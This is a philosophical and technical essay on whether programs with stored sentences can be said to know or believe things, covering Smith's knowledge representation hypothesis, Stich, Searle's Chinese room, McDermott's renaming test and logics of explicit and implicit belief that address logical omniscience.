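A survey of researchers in the field surprised Smith on this point. Most respondents said that their symbols represented things in the world, although they called their subject the representation of knowledge. To them, a structure in the network language KLONE might represent Don Quixote tilting at a windmill, but not the fact that he is doing so. Even a description of a whole situation may not be a belief, since a program could store it as a plan or as part of a story. Smith found a similar limitation in 3-LISP. A programmer can set x to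 3, or have the program check whether x is 3, but cannot state in the language that x is 3.

Reading data structures as sentences also has a practical use. Levesque and Brachman argue that the conditions under which those sentences would be true determine which inferences the system should make. A bare node has no truth conditions, so it gives no such guidance about what to infer.

### Deleting and altering stored items

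With a program, anyone can check clause (b) by deleting or altering an item and asking the same questions again. The two colour programs give these results, where a dash stands for "Beats me.":

| Change | snow | grass | vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List program as it stands | white | green | green |
| Delete color(snow, white) | – | green | green |
| Delete color(vegetation, green) | white | – | – |
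| Alter it to color(vegetation, brown) | white | brown | brown |
| Delete madeof(grass, vegetation) | white | – | green |
| Delete the rule that things have the colour of what they consist of | white | – | green |
| Instruction program as it stands | white | green | – |
| Delete its grass line | white | – | – |

Every item in the table, including the grass line in the instruction program, affects at least one answer, so only clause (a) distinguishes the two programs.

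Altering an item usually provides better evidence than deleting it. A deletion might change an answer for an irrelevant reason, such as by shifting other entries to the wrong place in memory. If changing "green" to "brown" makes the program answer "brown" for both grass and vegetation, an irrelevant cause is much less likely, because the answers changed in just the way the new entry would lead us to expect.

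The test can also mislead. Deleting the general instruction to consult the list removes every answer, but nobody would say that the instruction expresses the belief that snow is white. An item that expresses a particular belief should affect the answers that depend on that belief and no others.

The opposite mistake is possible when the program has more than one way to reach an answer. Suppose someone adds color(grass, green) to the list. The program can now either look up the colour of grass or derive it from the colour of vegetation. Deleting only color(grass, green) or only color(vegetation, green) leaves the answer "green" unchanged. An investigator who tried one deletion at a time might conclude that neither entry affects the program's answer about grass, because the effect appears only when both are deleted. If "essential" in clause (b) meant that each part must be indispensable by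 itself, adding a correct fact could stop a program from satisfying the hypothesis, which can't be what Smith intended.

Deleting an item also doesn't show what it means. Removing madeof(grass, vegetation) and removing the general rule produce the same answers in the table, although the entry is about grass and the rule is about everything. Adding madeof(hedge, vegetation) would distinguish the two deletions, because the program could derive that a hedge is green if only the grass entry were missing, but not if the rule were.

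Smith's dinosaur example suggests a separate part for each known fact, but his general wording requires only that the parts give an account of what the process knows. His other example fits this wording, because the thought that the sun will soon set might come from two stored items, that the sun sets every evening and that it is now tea time, much as the list program derives the colour of grass.

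### The strong and weak versions

Smith thought people had to distinguish two versions of the hypothesis before they could fairly ask whether it is true. In the strong version, knowing is necessarily representational, so nothing can know anything without parts of the kind he described. The weak version claims only that it is possible to build a system that uses such parts to know things. Smith's statement is about any intelligent process, so it expresses the strong version.

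The strong version is false if even one system clearly knows things but has no parts that we naturally read as statements of what it knows. One well-known candidate is Daniel Dennett's chess program, which seems to want its queen out early although no part of it states that goal. A defender can deny that such a system really knows anything, or insist that it contains the statements in a code nobody has deciphered. To make the strong version testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what they count as knowing and what they count as representing. Smith observed that the field had no agreed account of either.

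The weak version is hard to refute for a different reason. However many programs fail, the next one might succeed. A refutation would therefore need a general argument that no system of this kind could know anything. One success would prove the weak version, if people agreed that it was a success. The list program satisfies both clauses on a small scale, but few people would say it knows what snow is.

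McCarthy's project needed only the weak version. Someone could accept the strong version but reject the weak one by holding that knowledge requires both inner statements and something that no machine can have.

Smith saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one. He used the hypothesis as a working assumption because he thought it deserved attention, but told readers they did not have to believe it. Brachman and Levesque avoid the dispute by turning the two clauses into a definition. They call a system knowledge-based if it was designed to satisfy both, and leave it to research to determine how much intelligent behaviour depends on such knowledge.

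### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had been defending a similar claim about human minds since the 1970s. He held that believing snow is white consists of having an inner sentence with that meaning, stored or active in the way beliefs are, and that thinking consists of causal processes that transform such sentences according to their structure. Philosophers call this inner language mentalese, and Smith borrowed the word when he wrote that AI researchers hoped to discover a "mechanical mentalese".

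Fodor meant his theory to explain how people and some other animals think, while Smith's hypothesis covers every intelligent mechanism. If human brains are intelligent mechanisms, the strong version implies something close to Fodor's theory. The reverse does not hold, because Fodor's theory could be true of people even if some machine or alien knew things without inner sentences.

Fodor also required more structure. He held that mental sentences consist of parts that recur in other sentences, which would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Suppose a machine has a row of switches, in which switch 17 records that snow is white and switch 18 that snow is cold. The switches share no component for snow, so they do not form a language in Fodor's sense. They might still satisfy the exact wording of Smith's two clauses, though perhaps not his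 looser description of the parts as roughly linguistic.

Fodor and Smith also treat meaning differently. For Fodor, a mental sentence has meaning whether or not anyone reads it, and he later tried to explain that meaning by causal connections between symbols and things in the world. Smith's hypothesis is only about what observers take the parts to represent, and it doesn't explain what makes their interpretation correct.

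Smith thought that critics of AI, including Fodor and John Searle, often went wrong by confusing a whole process with the interpreter inside it. When Smith thinks about a sunset, he does the thinking, while at most some component of his mind inspects a representation. The component's blindness to meaning does not show that Smith is blind to it. Having representations inside him also does not mean that he can examine them. Smith compared assuming that he could to expecting a camera to photograph its own shutter.

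### Meaning and mechanism in Smith's last book

Smith continued to have doubts about stored sentences, and in the early 1990s he criticized Cyc for some of the same reasons. In *Computational Reflections* (2026), which MIT Press published after his death, he returned to the broader question of how meaning relates to causes.

One of the book's examples is the common division of a computer's memory into program and data. Smith points out that changing the contents of either part can change what the machine does, and that nothing in the bit patterns marks one part as program and the other as data. The division comes from our interpretation. This agrees with the deletion test on the colour programs, in which both the list and the instructions were causes of behaviour.

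Smith mainly argues that meaning has no immediate effect on what a machine does, yet nothing would count as computing without it. Suppose a program meant to list the prime numbers prints "38". This is a mistake, but no one could discover it from the two characters alone, because in base eleven they would stand for forty-one, which is prime. The output is wrong because it stands for thirty-eight, which is not prime, but numbers have no physical effect inside a computer.

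In the 1982 statement, meaning is mainly something observers find in a mechanism that would run the same way without them. In the later book, meaning is also the standard by which the mechanism gets things right or wrong. The entry color(sky, yellow) plays its causal role just as well as color(snow, white) does, and deleting either one has the same kind of effect. The entry about the sky is false because the sky isn't yellow, but the list program has no way of detecting the sky's colour.

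## Is a stored sentence enough for a belief?

The list program's entry about the sky satisfies both of Smith's clauses, even though the program could never correct it in response to the actual sky. Satisfying the clauses may therefore not be enough for belief, which leaves open what else a stored sentence would have to do.

### One sentence in five systems

The example of a driver who hears that a bridge is closed provides a convenient sentence. Suppose five systems contain it, in the form closed(bridge):

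| System | What happens to closed(bridge) |
|---|---|
| File | It sits on a disk, and no program ever opens it. |
| Database | The program prints it when someone asks about the bridge, and does nothing else with it. |
| What-if store | The program keeps it under the heading "suppose" and works out what would follow. |
| Knowledge base | The program keeps it as an ordinary entry and infers other entries from it. |
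| Route planner | The program takes the bridge off its road map, finds the shortest remaining route and steers a delivery van along it. |

The file doesn't believe that the bridge is closed, because the sentence in it does no more than a comment in a program. The what-if store doesn't believe it either, although it does much more with the sentence than the database does, so the amount of processing can't determine whether a program has a belief. The route planner is the case where it is most tempting to attribute one, since a passenger who saw the van turn towards the tunnel might well say, "It thinks the bridge is closed." People will probably disagree about the database and the knowledge base.

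### Information for somebody else

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy pointed out that a program that plans trips has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers. It also has to treat the information in books somehow, "perhaps by ascribing to them a passive form of knowledge". His remark fits the file and the database. It makes sense from the traveller's point of view, because a printed notice, the database and a clerk can all answer a question about the bridge.

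But McCarthy also proposed a stricter test. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Suppose Ann believes that the bridge is closed. We expect her to say so if we ask, to go another way, to realise that her bus can't cross, and to be puzzled if she sees cars driving over. We can expect only the first of these from the database, and none from the file. Passive knowledge therefore seems to be information that somebody else can use to form a belief. (A file that a program reads before it acts, such as an AI agent's notes, is a different case.)

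### Inference alongside other beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asked what distinguishes beliefs from other states that carry information in a person's head. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. If their minds store the rule, it helps produce their beliefs about sentences, but it seems wrong to say that they believe the rule. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief".

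Another of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch appeared in front of or behind the rest. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could report only the depth.

Stich identified two features that beliefs have and subdoxastic states lack, access and inferential integration. People can normally report what they believe and become conscious of it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", as he put it, because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other if the person has suitable further beliefs. Suppose someone believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that the rule belongs to English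 grammar, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't draw that conclusion if the rule is merely stored in the part of her mind that processes language.

We can apply the same test to the bridge by giving each system the further sentence that if the bridge is closed, the mayor has broken a promise. The knowledge base can derive that the mayor has broken a promise, even if its designers never thought to connect bridges with promises. The route planner can't, because it can use closed(bridge) only to take a road off the map. By this standard, the planner's entry is more like the shift registered by the visual system than like Ann's belief.

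The database has the opposite problem, since it can report the sentence but can't infer anything from it. A later discussion with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a similar case. A person is disposed to judge that a principle of grammar is true and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it is true, but isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Reporting is therefore possible without integration. The database's reports also fall far short of conscious access. If belief requires consciousness, then presumably none of the five systems believes anything, whatever it does with its sentences.

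Integration comes in degrees. People don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, so a program shouldn't have to either, though it is hard to say how much it must infer.

Integration also can't be sufficient by itself. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Stich discusses, held that using something as a premise is some reason to say one believes it. Harman applied this even to the stimulation of a person's retinas, which he regarded as data for inferences about what the person sees. Stich replied that states other than beliefs might take part in inference. The what-if store is a simpler example. The program uses closed(bridge) there as a premise, and can apply the same rules to it as in the knowledge base, but closed(bridge) is only a supposition.

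### Action and evidence

The route planner draws few conclusions from its entry, but it does act on the entry. A belief guides action only in combination with a goal. Someone who wants to cross the river and believes that the bridge is closed will take the tunnel, while a repair worker with the same belief may drive straight to the bridge. A van wired to turn left whenever its memory contained closed(bridge) would therefore not meet the condition, even if turning left happened to be right that day.

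This suggests testing the program by changing its goal, leaving the entry alone, and checking whether the new behaviour also makes sense for something that believes the bridge is closed. The route planner passes as long as its goals are destinations, since it takes the tunnel for deliveries across the river and ignores the entry for others. But the entry wouldn't help it send a repair crew to every closed road, because the program can use the entry only to avoid the bridge.

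Philosophers have long connected belief with both speech and action, and the two can conflict. A man may sincerely say that the bridge is closed, then drive up to the barrier out of habit. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that because of such conflicts, only one of these connections can be part of what belief is, and he opposes giving priority to speech. If he is right, the route planner is a better candidate for belief than the database, which can only print the sentence. The choice between speech and action matters more for language models, because their statements are often the easiest thing to observe.

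Beliefs should also respond to evidence. Stich observed that there are many ways a person could come to believe that a dot is displaced on one retina, such as reading an instrument or hearing it from somebody trustworthy. Probably no belief could produce the corresponding state in the visual system. Evidence can also remove a belief, as when Ann sees a bus crossing the bridge and decides that the bridge must have reopened. People sometimes cling to a belief despite the evidence, so the condition can require only that some evidence could change the belief.

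The knowledge base fails this condition if an operator has to type in every change. Suppose the operator enters that a bus is crossing the bridge. Without a rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge, the program will keep both that entry and closed(bridge) without detecting a conflict. If the operator then deletes closed(bridge), the operator has responded to the evidence, not the program. A route planner that receives traffic reports could delete the entry on its own when vehicles start crossing. But a programmer could add similar reports and rules to the knowledge base, so this is a weakness of the particular system and not of stored sentences in general.

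### Holding a sentence true

The what-if store could have all these abilities and still hold "The bridge is closed" only as a supposition. The supposition would lack assertional force, which a sentence has when somebody puts it forward as true instead of merely writing it down.

Smith argued that nothing in LISP has assertional force, which is why a programmer can't state in 3-LISP that x is 3. The expression (ATOM 'A) tests whether A is an atom, or simple symbol. It evaluates to true, but adding it to the data doesn't assert anything. Writing (EQUAL T (ATOM 'A)), or "it is true that A is an atom", doesn't help, because this is another expression that could be true or false.

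The same goes for the bridge. If someone adds true(closed(bridge)) to the what-if store, the program can put that under "suppose" as well. Since no further sentence will turn the supposition into a belief, the difference must lie in what the program does with its sentences. Suppose both programs know that the number 7 bus uses the bridge:

```
What-if store
    suppose:        closed(bridge)
    entry:          uses(bus7, bridge)
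    rule:           closed(X), uses(Y, X) → diverted(Y)
    may conclude:   closed(bridge) → diverted(bus7)

Knowledge base
    entry:          closed(bridge)
    entry:          uses(bus7, bridge)
    rule:           closed(X), uses(Y, X) → diverted(Y)
    may conclude:   diverted(bus7)
```

Both programs derive diverted(bus7) by the same step. When the what-if store drops its supposition, it has to drop this result too, keeping only the conditional sentence that if the bridge is closed, the bus is on diversion. The knowledge base keeps the result and can use it in later inferences or to answer a caller. The heading "suppose" matters only because of this difference. If the what-if store also returned to callers the result that the bus was on diversion, it would be treating the sentence as true despite the heading.

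Smith thought that LISP would need a fundamentally new design to have assertional force, and added that neither its semantics nor its users' assumptions supply any. Database users often do supply some, by assuming that whoever runs the database means its entries to be true, as people assume with a noticeboard. But then the people who run the database are the ones claiming that the bridge is closed. The database itself need not believe it, just as a noticeboard doesn't believe its notices.

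A similar doubt applies to the knowledge base. Imagine that a novelist uses the same software to keep track of her plot. Her invented town has a closed bridge and a number 7 bus, and her program makes exactly the same inferences as the one in the traffic office. If the traffic office's program believes that a bridge is closed, it is hard to see why hers doesn't, since the two programs differ only in what people use them for. The route planner has a stronger claim to belief because it sends a real van to the tunnel, which wastes fuel if the bridge is open.

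### McDermott's renaming test

People are tempted to credit these systems with beliefs partly because the systems contain English words. Drew McDermott complained about such words in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Ireson-Paine, in a commentary that borrows the paper's title, explains that McDermott was ridiculing programmers who name things after what they would like a program to do instead of what it does. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". One of his targets was the "is a" link, which a programmer might draw from "Fido" to "dog". A reader takes the link to mean what "is a" means in English, though the program may only copy properties from one item to the other.

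McDermott's best-known example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this begs the question and may mislead the researcher most of all. He recommends calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes this passage, and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces it.

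Here is the knowledge base after the same treatment:

```
Before                                  After
closed(bridge)                          G1(G2)
uses(bus7, bridge)                      G3(G4, G2)
closed(X), uses(Y, X) → diverted(Y)     G1(X), G3(Y, X) → G5(Y)

Result: diverted(bus7)                  Result: G5(G4)
```

This program runs exactly as before, as the coded version of the list program did. But its entries could just as well mean that measles is contagious, that Ann has measles, and that anyone with a contagious disease must stay at home. On that reading, the program has derived that Ann must stay at home.

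After renaming, the file holds only a meaningless string. The database answers a query about G2 with G1(G2), which is useful only to people who have kept a list of the old names. In the what-if store, the heading "suppose" becomes something like G6, and an investigator would have to discover that the program never keeps a plain conclusion drawn from an entry under G6. That difference survives the renaming because it lies in the program's behaviour. A heading such as "BELIEFS" would likewise be justified only if the program treated the entries under it in a distinctive way that survived renaming.

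The route planner loses the least. An investigator can add and remove G1(G2) and see that the van avoids one particular bridge when the entry is present and crosses it otherwise. They can infer that G2 has to do with the bridge and G1 with whether a road is passable. They could not be sure that G1 means "closed", though, because "dangerous" or "forbidden" would produce the same detour.

Under this test, anyone who claims that a program believes something has to support the claim with what the program does. The renamed entries could still mean something, since a person's brain has no English labels either.

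### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle argued that what a program does with its symbols can never be enough for belief. The main target of his paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. According to the view Searle called strong AI, a program like this literally understands the story.

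Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. By following the rules, he hands out certain Chinese symbols in response to others, recognising them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, Searle concluded that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

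If one of the Chinese sentences means that the bridge is closed, Searle can give the correct answer about the number 7 bus without knowing that a bridge is involved. Surely he doesn't come to believe that the bridge is closed by handling a sentence he can't read. He thought people were speaking metaphorically when they said a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, because tools serve human purposes, and he held that computers understand nothing. McCarthy, by contrast, was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats.

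The systems reply, as Searle calls it, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands the story. Smith similarly complained about confusing a process with the interpreter inside it. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

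Stich's condition could also explain why the man lacks the belief. Suppose he believes, in English, that he should take the tunnel whenever the bridge is closed. Memorising the Chinese sentence won't lead him to take the tunnel, because the sentence is isolated from his beliefs, as a stored rule of grammar would be. His ignorance therefore doesn't show that a system whose sentences were all properly connected would also lack beliefs. Searle accepted that the man's English and Chinese would have little to do with each other, but he denied that they were even remotely alike. The English part knows that the stories are about hamburgers, he wrote, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. To answer him, a defender of the system has to explain what could make its symbols be about hamburgers or a bridge.

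### Inferential role and causal connection

One answer is that a sentence gets its content from its inferential role, meaning the inferences that lead to it and from it. On this account, the knowledge base's sentence has the most content. The what-if store's sentence also has some, as it should, because supposing that the bridge is closed has the same content as believing it. What the file and the database store gets no content this way, and the route planner's entry gets little, because it takes part in only one kind of step.

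*Epistemology and Cognition* (Fetzer, 1991) summarises a debate about this idea. William Rapaport defended a purely syntactic account of meaning against Searle, and Neal Jahren objected that Rapaport had assumed what he needed to prove, that people process language as a computer would. Yorick Wilks made a related objection to McDermott's own work in logic, which he thought rested on the mistaken belief that a network of inferences might be enough for having something in mind.

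This worry is serious because the three lines of the renamed knowledge base fit measles as well as they fit the bridge. Adding the renamed versions of sentences about rivers, tolls and lorries would soon rule out the measles reading. But Smith noted that formal descriptions of this kind always allow infinitely many interpretations, by results in logic such as the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. More entries can make the strange interpretations harder to think of, but they can't eliminate them all.

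A causal connection to the bridge might make the symbol stand for it. *Reading McDermott* (Akman, 2003) quotes McDermott's later view that if symbols denote anything, it is because the right kind of causal chains connect them to it. The robot reply to the Chinese room argument uses the same idea, proposing to put the computer in a robot that can see and move. The causal connection helps the route planner most, especially if it has a camera or receives traffic reports. Its G2 stands for a bridge rather than measles because a particular bridge affects when the entry appears, and the entry affects what the van does about that bridge.

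It is difficult to say which causal chains are the right kind. Even the file is causally connected to the bridge if someone saw the barrier and typed the sentence, and so is a newspaper. Such a connection may explain why the sentence is about that bridge, but it would support attributing the belief to all five systems equally, and the file still has no beliefs. To favour the route planner, the reply needs a further condition that the system's own sensors or sources can change the entry, and that the entry can change what the system does.

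The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself and the room inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols would come from a camera and others would move the robot's legs, but he would still understand only the rules. This is a good answer to anyone who expects him to learn Chinese from the camera, but a weaker one to someone who ascribes the belief to the whole robot, because the robot's parts need not understand what the robot understands.

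Both replies could apply to a van with the knowledge base's rules and the route planner's sensors. Its sentence would combine with others in many ways, and the van could correct it by sensing the bridge. Searle would still not accept that the van believed anything merely because it ran the right program. He held that a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, and a van with all the rules and sensors might still lack whatever in the brain produces understanding.

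## Does a program believe everything that follows from its stored sentences?

The list program has no entry for the colour of grass, but it prints "It's green." when someone asks, because that follows from its other entries. Even if it already believed that grass is green before anyone asked, we shouldn't conclude that a program believes everything that follows from its entries. If it did, any program that stored the rules of chess would have a true belief about whether White can force a win from the opening position. The rules determine the answer, but nobody has yet worked it out.

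Logicians call a system logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of what it believes. People and programs are not logically omniscient, but the standard logic of belief implies that they are.

### Truth in every possible world

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this logic in 1962. It uses possible worlds, which are ways things could be, each complete enough that every sentence is either true or false in it. On Hintikka's account, a person believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every world that fits their beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that the bridge is closed but has no idea whether it is raining there. The bridge is closed in every world that fits her beliefs, but it is raining in only some of them.

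Logical omniscience follows in three lines, much as Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, derive it:

1. Suppose an agent believes certain sentences, and another sentence α follows from them.
2. Those sentences are all true in every world that fits the agent's beliefs, so α is true in every such world too.
3. Therefore the agent believes α.

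Hector Levesque, co-author of the textbook with the two colour programs, wanted a more realistic notion of belief for knowledge bases. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, objected to three further features of the possible-worlds account:

- An agent believes every valid sentence, meaning every sentence that is true in all possible worlds. Someone who has never heard of Teddington believes that it is either raining in Teddington or not.
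- An agent who believes a sentence believes every sentence logically equivalent to it, however hard the equivalence is to see.
- An agent who believes both a sentence and its negation believes everything. No world fits such beliefs, so there is no world in which any given sentence fails to be true.

The last feature is especially awkward for databases. If two clerks entered conflicting reports about the bridge, the traffic office's program would believe every claim, including unrelated ones such as that Ann has measles.

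One could avoid all this by dropping the worlds and listing the sentences an agent believes. Levesque thought this drew too many distinctions. A list can contain "the bridge or the tunnel is closed" without "the tunnel or the bridge is closed", although the order makes no difference to what someone believes. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, discusses the same complaint about "and". Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, had replied that an agent who believes one version need not believe the other. Reichgelt agrees, and adds that anyone who disagrees can include a rule for swapping the two halves.

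The reply is right about some programs, because a program that compares sentences symbol by symbol may find one version and miss the other. But adding rules for harmless rewordings one at a time doesn't explain why the rewordings are harmless, and Levesque wanted a theory of meaning that would.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque solved the problem by separating two kinds of belief. In his logic, Bα means the agent explicitly believes α, or actively holds it to be true. Lα means the agent implicitly believes α, because α follows from its explicit beliefs. He kept possible-worlds semantics for L, where logical omniscience is not a problem because what follows from a set of beliefs doesn't depend on how hard it is to work out.

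For B, Levesque used situations, which are roughly parts of worlds. A situation can support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, or neither. The situation at the bridge, for example, might support neither the truth nor the falsity of a sentence about the weather in Teddington. He also allowed a situation to support both the truth and falsity of the same sentence, and called such situations incoherent.

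These are the truth conditions, with ∨ for "or":

```
A situation supports
    the truth of ¬α        when it supports the falsity of α
    the falsity of ¬α      when it supports the truth of α
    the truth of α ∧ β     when it supports the truth of both
    the falsity of α ∧ β   when it supports the falsity of at least one
    the truth of α ∨ β     when it supports the truth of at least one
    the falsity of α ∨ β   when it supports the falsity of both

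Bα is true when every situation in the agent's set
    supports the truth of α.

Lα is true when α is true in every possible world
    compatible with some situation in the agent's set.
```

The agent's set contains the situations that could be the actual one, given what the agent explicitly believes. A world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports. No world is compatible with an incoherent situation, because no world makes a sentence both true and false. These definitions imply that an agent implicitly believes whatever it explicitly believes.

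Levesque restricted the logic in two ways. It has no quantifiers, and neither belief operator can apply to a sentence that already contains a belief operator, so it can't express Ann's beliefs about what the traffic office believes. Others later removed both restrictions.

### A model with two situations

Let p be "the bridge is closed" and q be "the number 7 bus is on diversion". The sentence ¬p ∨ q, "the bridge is not closed or the bus is on diversion", is how logicians write "if the bridge is closed, the bus is on diversion". Suppose the agent's set contains only two situations. The first supports both the truth and the falsity of p, but neither the truth nor the falsity of q. The second supports the truth of both p and q, and the falsity of neither.

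| Sentence | First situation supports its truth | Second situation supports its truth | Explicit belief | Implicit belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬p ∨ q | yes, through ¬p | yes, through q | yes | yes |
| q | no | yes | no | yes |
| ¬p | yes | no | no | no |
| q ∨ ¬q | no | yes | no | yes |

The agent explicitly believes that the bridge is closed and that if the bridge is closed, the bus is on diversion. It doesn't explicitly believe that the bus is on diversion, because the first situation doesn't support that claim.

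The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every compatible world. No world is compatible with the first situation. Every world compatible with the second makes p and q true, so the agent implicitly believes q.

The last row shows that the agent need not explicitly believe a valid sentence. An agent can also have contradictory beliefs without believing everything. If we remove the second situation from the model, the agent explicitly believes both p and ¬p, but still not q.

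### Why modus ponens fails

Suppose every situation in an agent's set supports both p and ¬p ∨ q. Each situation must then support ¬p or q. If it supports ¬p, it supports both the truth and the falsity of p, so it is incoherent. A coherent situation must therefore support q. If every situation in the set is coherent, the agent explicitly believes q, so modus ponens can fail only if the set contains an incoherent situation.

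Both situations support q ∨ (p ∧ ¬p), so the agent in the model explicitly believes that either the bus is on diversion or the bridge is both closed and not closed. To conclude that the bus is on diversion, it only has to rule out the second possibility, which is a contradiction.

Reichgelt objected that situations can't be inconsistent if they are parts of possible worlds, because worlds are always consistent, and that Levesque therefore needed to explain better what a situation is. One could reply that a situation is a body of information, which can be inconsistent, as when a traffic office receives conflicting reports about the bridge. But this interpretation doesn't suit the more common case, in which the reports agree and the office fails to draw a conclusion because nobody has thought about the buses yet.

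In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz makes a similar objection to using impossible worlds to explain such failures. He imagines making a chess move without noticing that it lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows how every piece can move, and if someone took him through the checkmate, he would learn nothing new from any step. It is hard to say in what impossible situation he thought the move was safe. It might be one where the opponent's bishop can't make its move, or where that move isn't a threat, but he believed neither. Schwarz thinks he had the information he needed but failed to access it.

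Hintikka himself had turned to impossible worlds in 1975. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) explains that his worlds contain contradictions subtle enough for a competent reasoner to miss. Hintikka compared evaluating a sentence with "all" and "some" to drawing individuals from an urn. If the urn's contents change only after several draws, a sentence that needs fewer draws can't reveal the change. Missing the change is a more believable mistake than leaving open that a bridge is both closed and not closed. But p and ¬p ∨ q have no quantifiers and require no draws, so an agent in Hintikka's model who believes both must also believe q. Levesque's logic can block this inference only because its contradictions are blatant.

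### Perfect reasoning in a weaker logic

Levesque's first theorem connects explicit belief with relevance logic, whose supporters reject the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything and want an argument's premises to be relevant to its conclusion. According to the theorem, an agent who explicitly believes α must also explicitly believe β exactly when α entails β in relevance logic. In that logic, p ∧ ¬p doesn't entail q, and p doesn't entail q ∨ ¬q. But p ∨ q does entail q ∨ p, so the order of the sentences joined by "or" doesn't affect what the agent explicitly believes.

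The theorem also shows that Levesque's agents must believe every conclusion that relevance logic allows, however long it would take to find. *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1995) makes this precise by defining a weaker propositional logic, related to relevance logic, and showing that these agents are perfect reasoners in it.

Fagin and Halpern had already found an example, which Reichgelt reports. Suppose an agent explicitly believes "p or not p", "q or not q" and so on for a hundred atomic sentences, which are sentences without "and", "or" or "not" in them. Every situation in the agent's set then supports the truth or the falsity of each atomic sentence, which is enough to support the truth of every valid sentence built from them. The agent must therefore explicitly believe all those valid sentences. A truth table for one that uses all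 hundred atomic sentences would need more than a million trillion trillion lines.

Yet Levesque also proved that explicit belief can be computed quickly for sentences in conjunctive normal form. Such a sentence consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of atomic sentences or their negations joined by "or". For example, p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) has the two clauses p and ¬p ∨ q. If a knowledge base and a query both have this form, the time needed to decide whether the first entails the second in relevance logic grows at most in proportion to the product of their lengths. In classical logic the same problem is co-NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time.

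The difference has a simple explanation. In relevance logic, a knowledge base entails a clause exactly when the clause contains everything in one of the stored clauses. With the bridge example, where r is any other atomic sentence, this gives:

```
Stored clauses:  p        ¬p ∨ q

Query            Contains a stored clause?     Explicit belief?
p ∨ r            yes, p                        yes
q ∨ ¬p           yes, ¬p ∨ q                   yes
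q                no                            no
```

The program compares each clause of the query with one stored clause at a time and never combines two stored clauses to get a third. This makes it fast, but it is also why it misses q. It seems more natural to think of the incoherent situations as a mathematical description of a program that doesn't combine its entries than as strange possibilities that the program allows for.

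The hundred atomic sentences don't contradict this result, because the slow step can come earlier. Rewriting a sentence in conjunctive normal form can make it exponentially longer. If the designer has already written the knowledge base as a list of clauses, the program avoids much of this work, but it may still need to rewrite the queries.

### Deduction rules, awareness and belief bases

Other logicians avoided incoherent situations. Three of their proposals can describe an agent who believes p and ¬p ∨ q without believing q.

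Kurt Konolige's deduction model is the closest to a working program. Reichgelt describes an agent in this model as a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which need not be complete. The agent believes whatever it can derive by applying the rules any number of times. If the base set contains p and ¬p ∨ q, the agent believes q if it has a rule like modus ponens and doesn't otherwise.

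This is easy to implement, since a programmer can take a theorem prover and leave out some of its rules. But people use modus ponens all the time and still fail to reach conclusions that are a hundred steps away. Konolige therefore suggested giving each derivation a numerical cost. Sentences in the base set have a cost of 0, and modus ponens adds 1 to the combined cost of its premises, so if p and p → q are in the base set, q has a cost of 1. In a chain where each sentence implies the next, an agent with a cost limit of 10 would get from the first sentence to the eleventh. Reichgelt noticed a flaw in the notation. It joins the cost to the sentence with "and", so a rule that infers β from α ∧ β could remove the cost and leave the sentence. He showed how to fix this by treating cost as a relation between a sentence and a number.

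Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic in which an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. The agent can be aware of any set of sentences. If it explicitly believes p and ¬p ∨ q but is not aware of q, it believes q only implicitly.

Reichgelt found it odd that someone could be aware of "if the bridge is closed, the bus is on diversion" without being aware of "the bus is on diversion". One could require an agent who is aware of a sentence to be aware of its parts. But then an agent who explicitly believes this conditional and "the bridge is closed" must also explicitly believe "the bus is on diversion", because the agent already believes it implicitly and is now aware of it. Giordani points out in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* that this requirement brings back closure under implication, which the logic was supposed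 to avoid.

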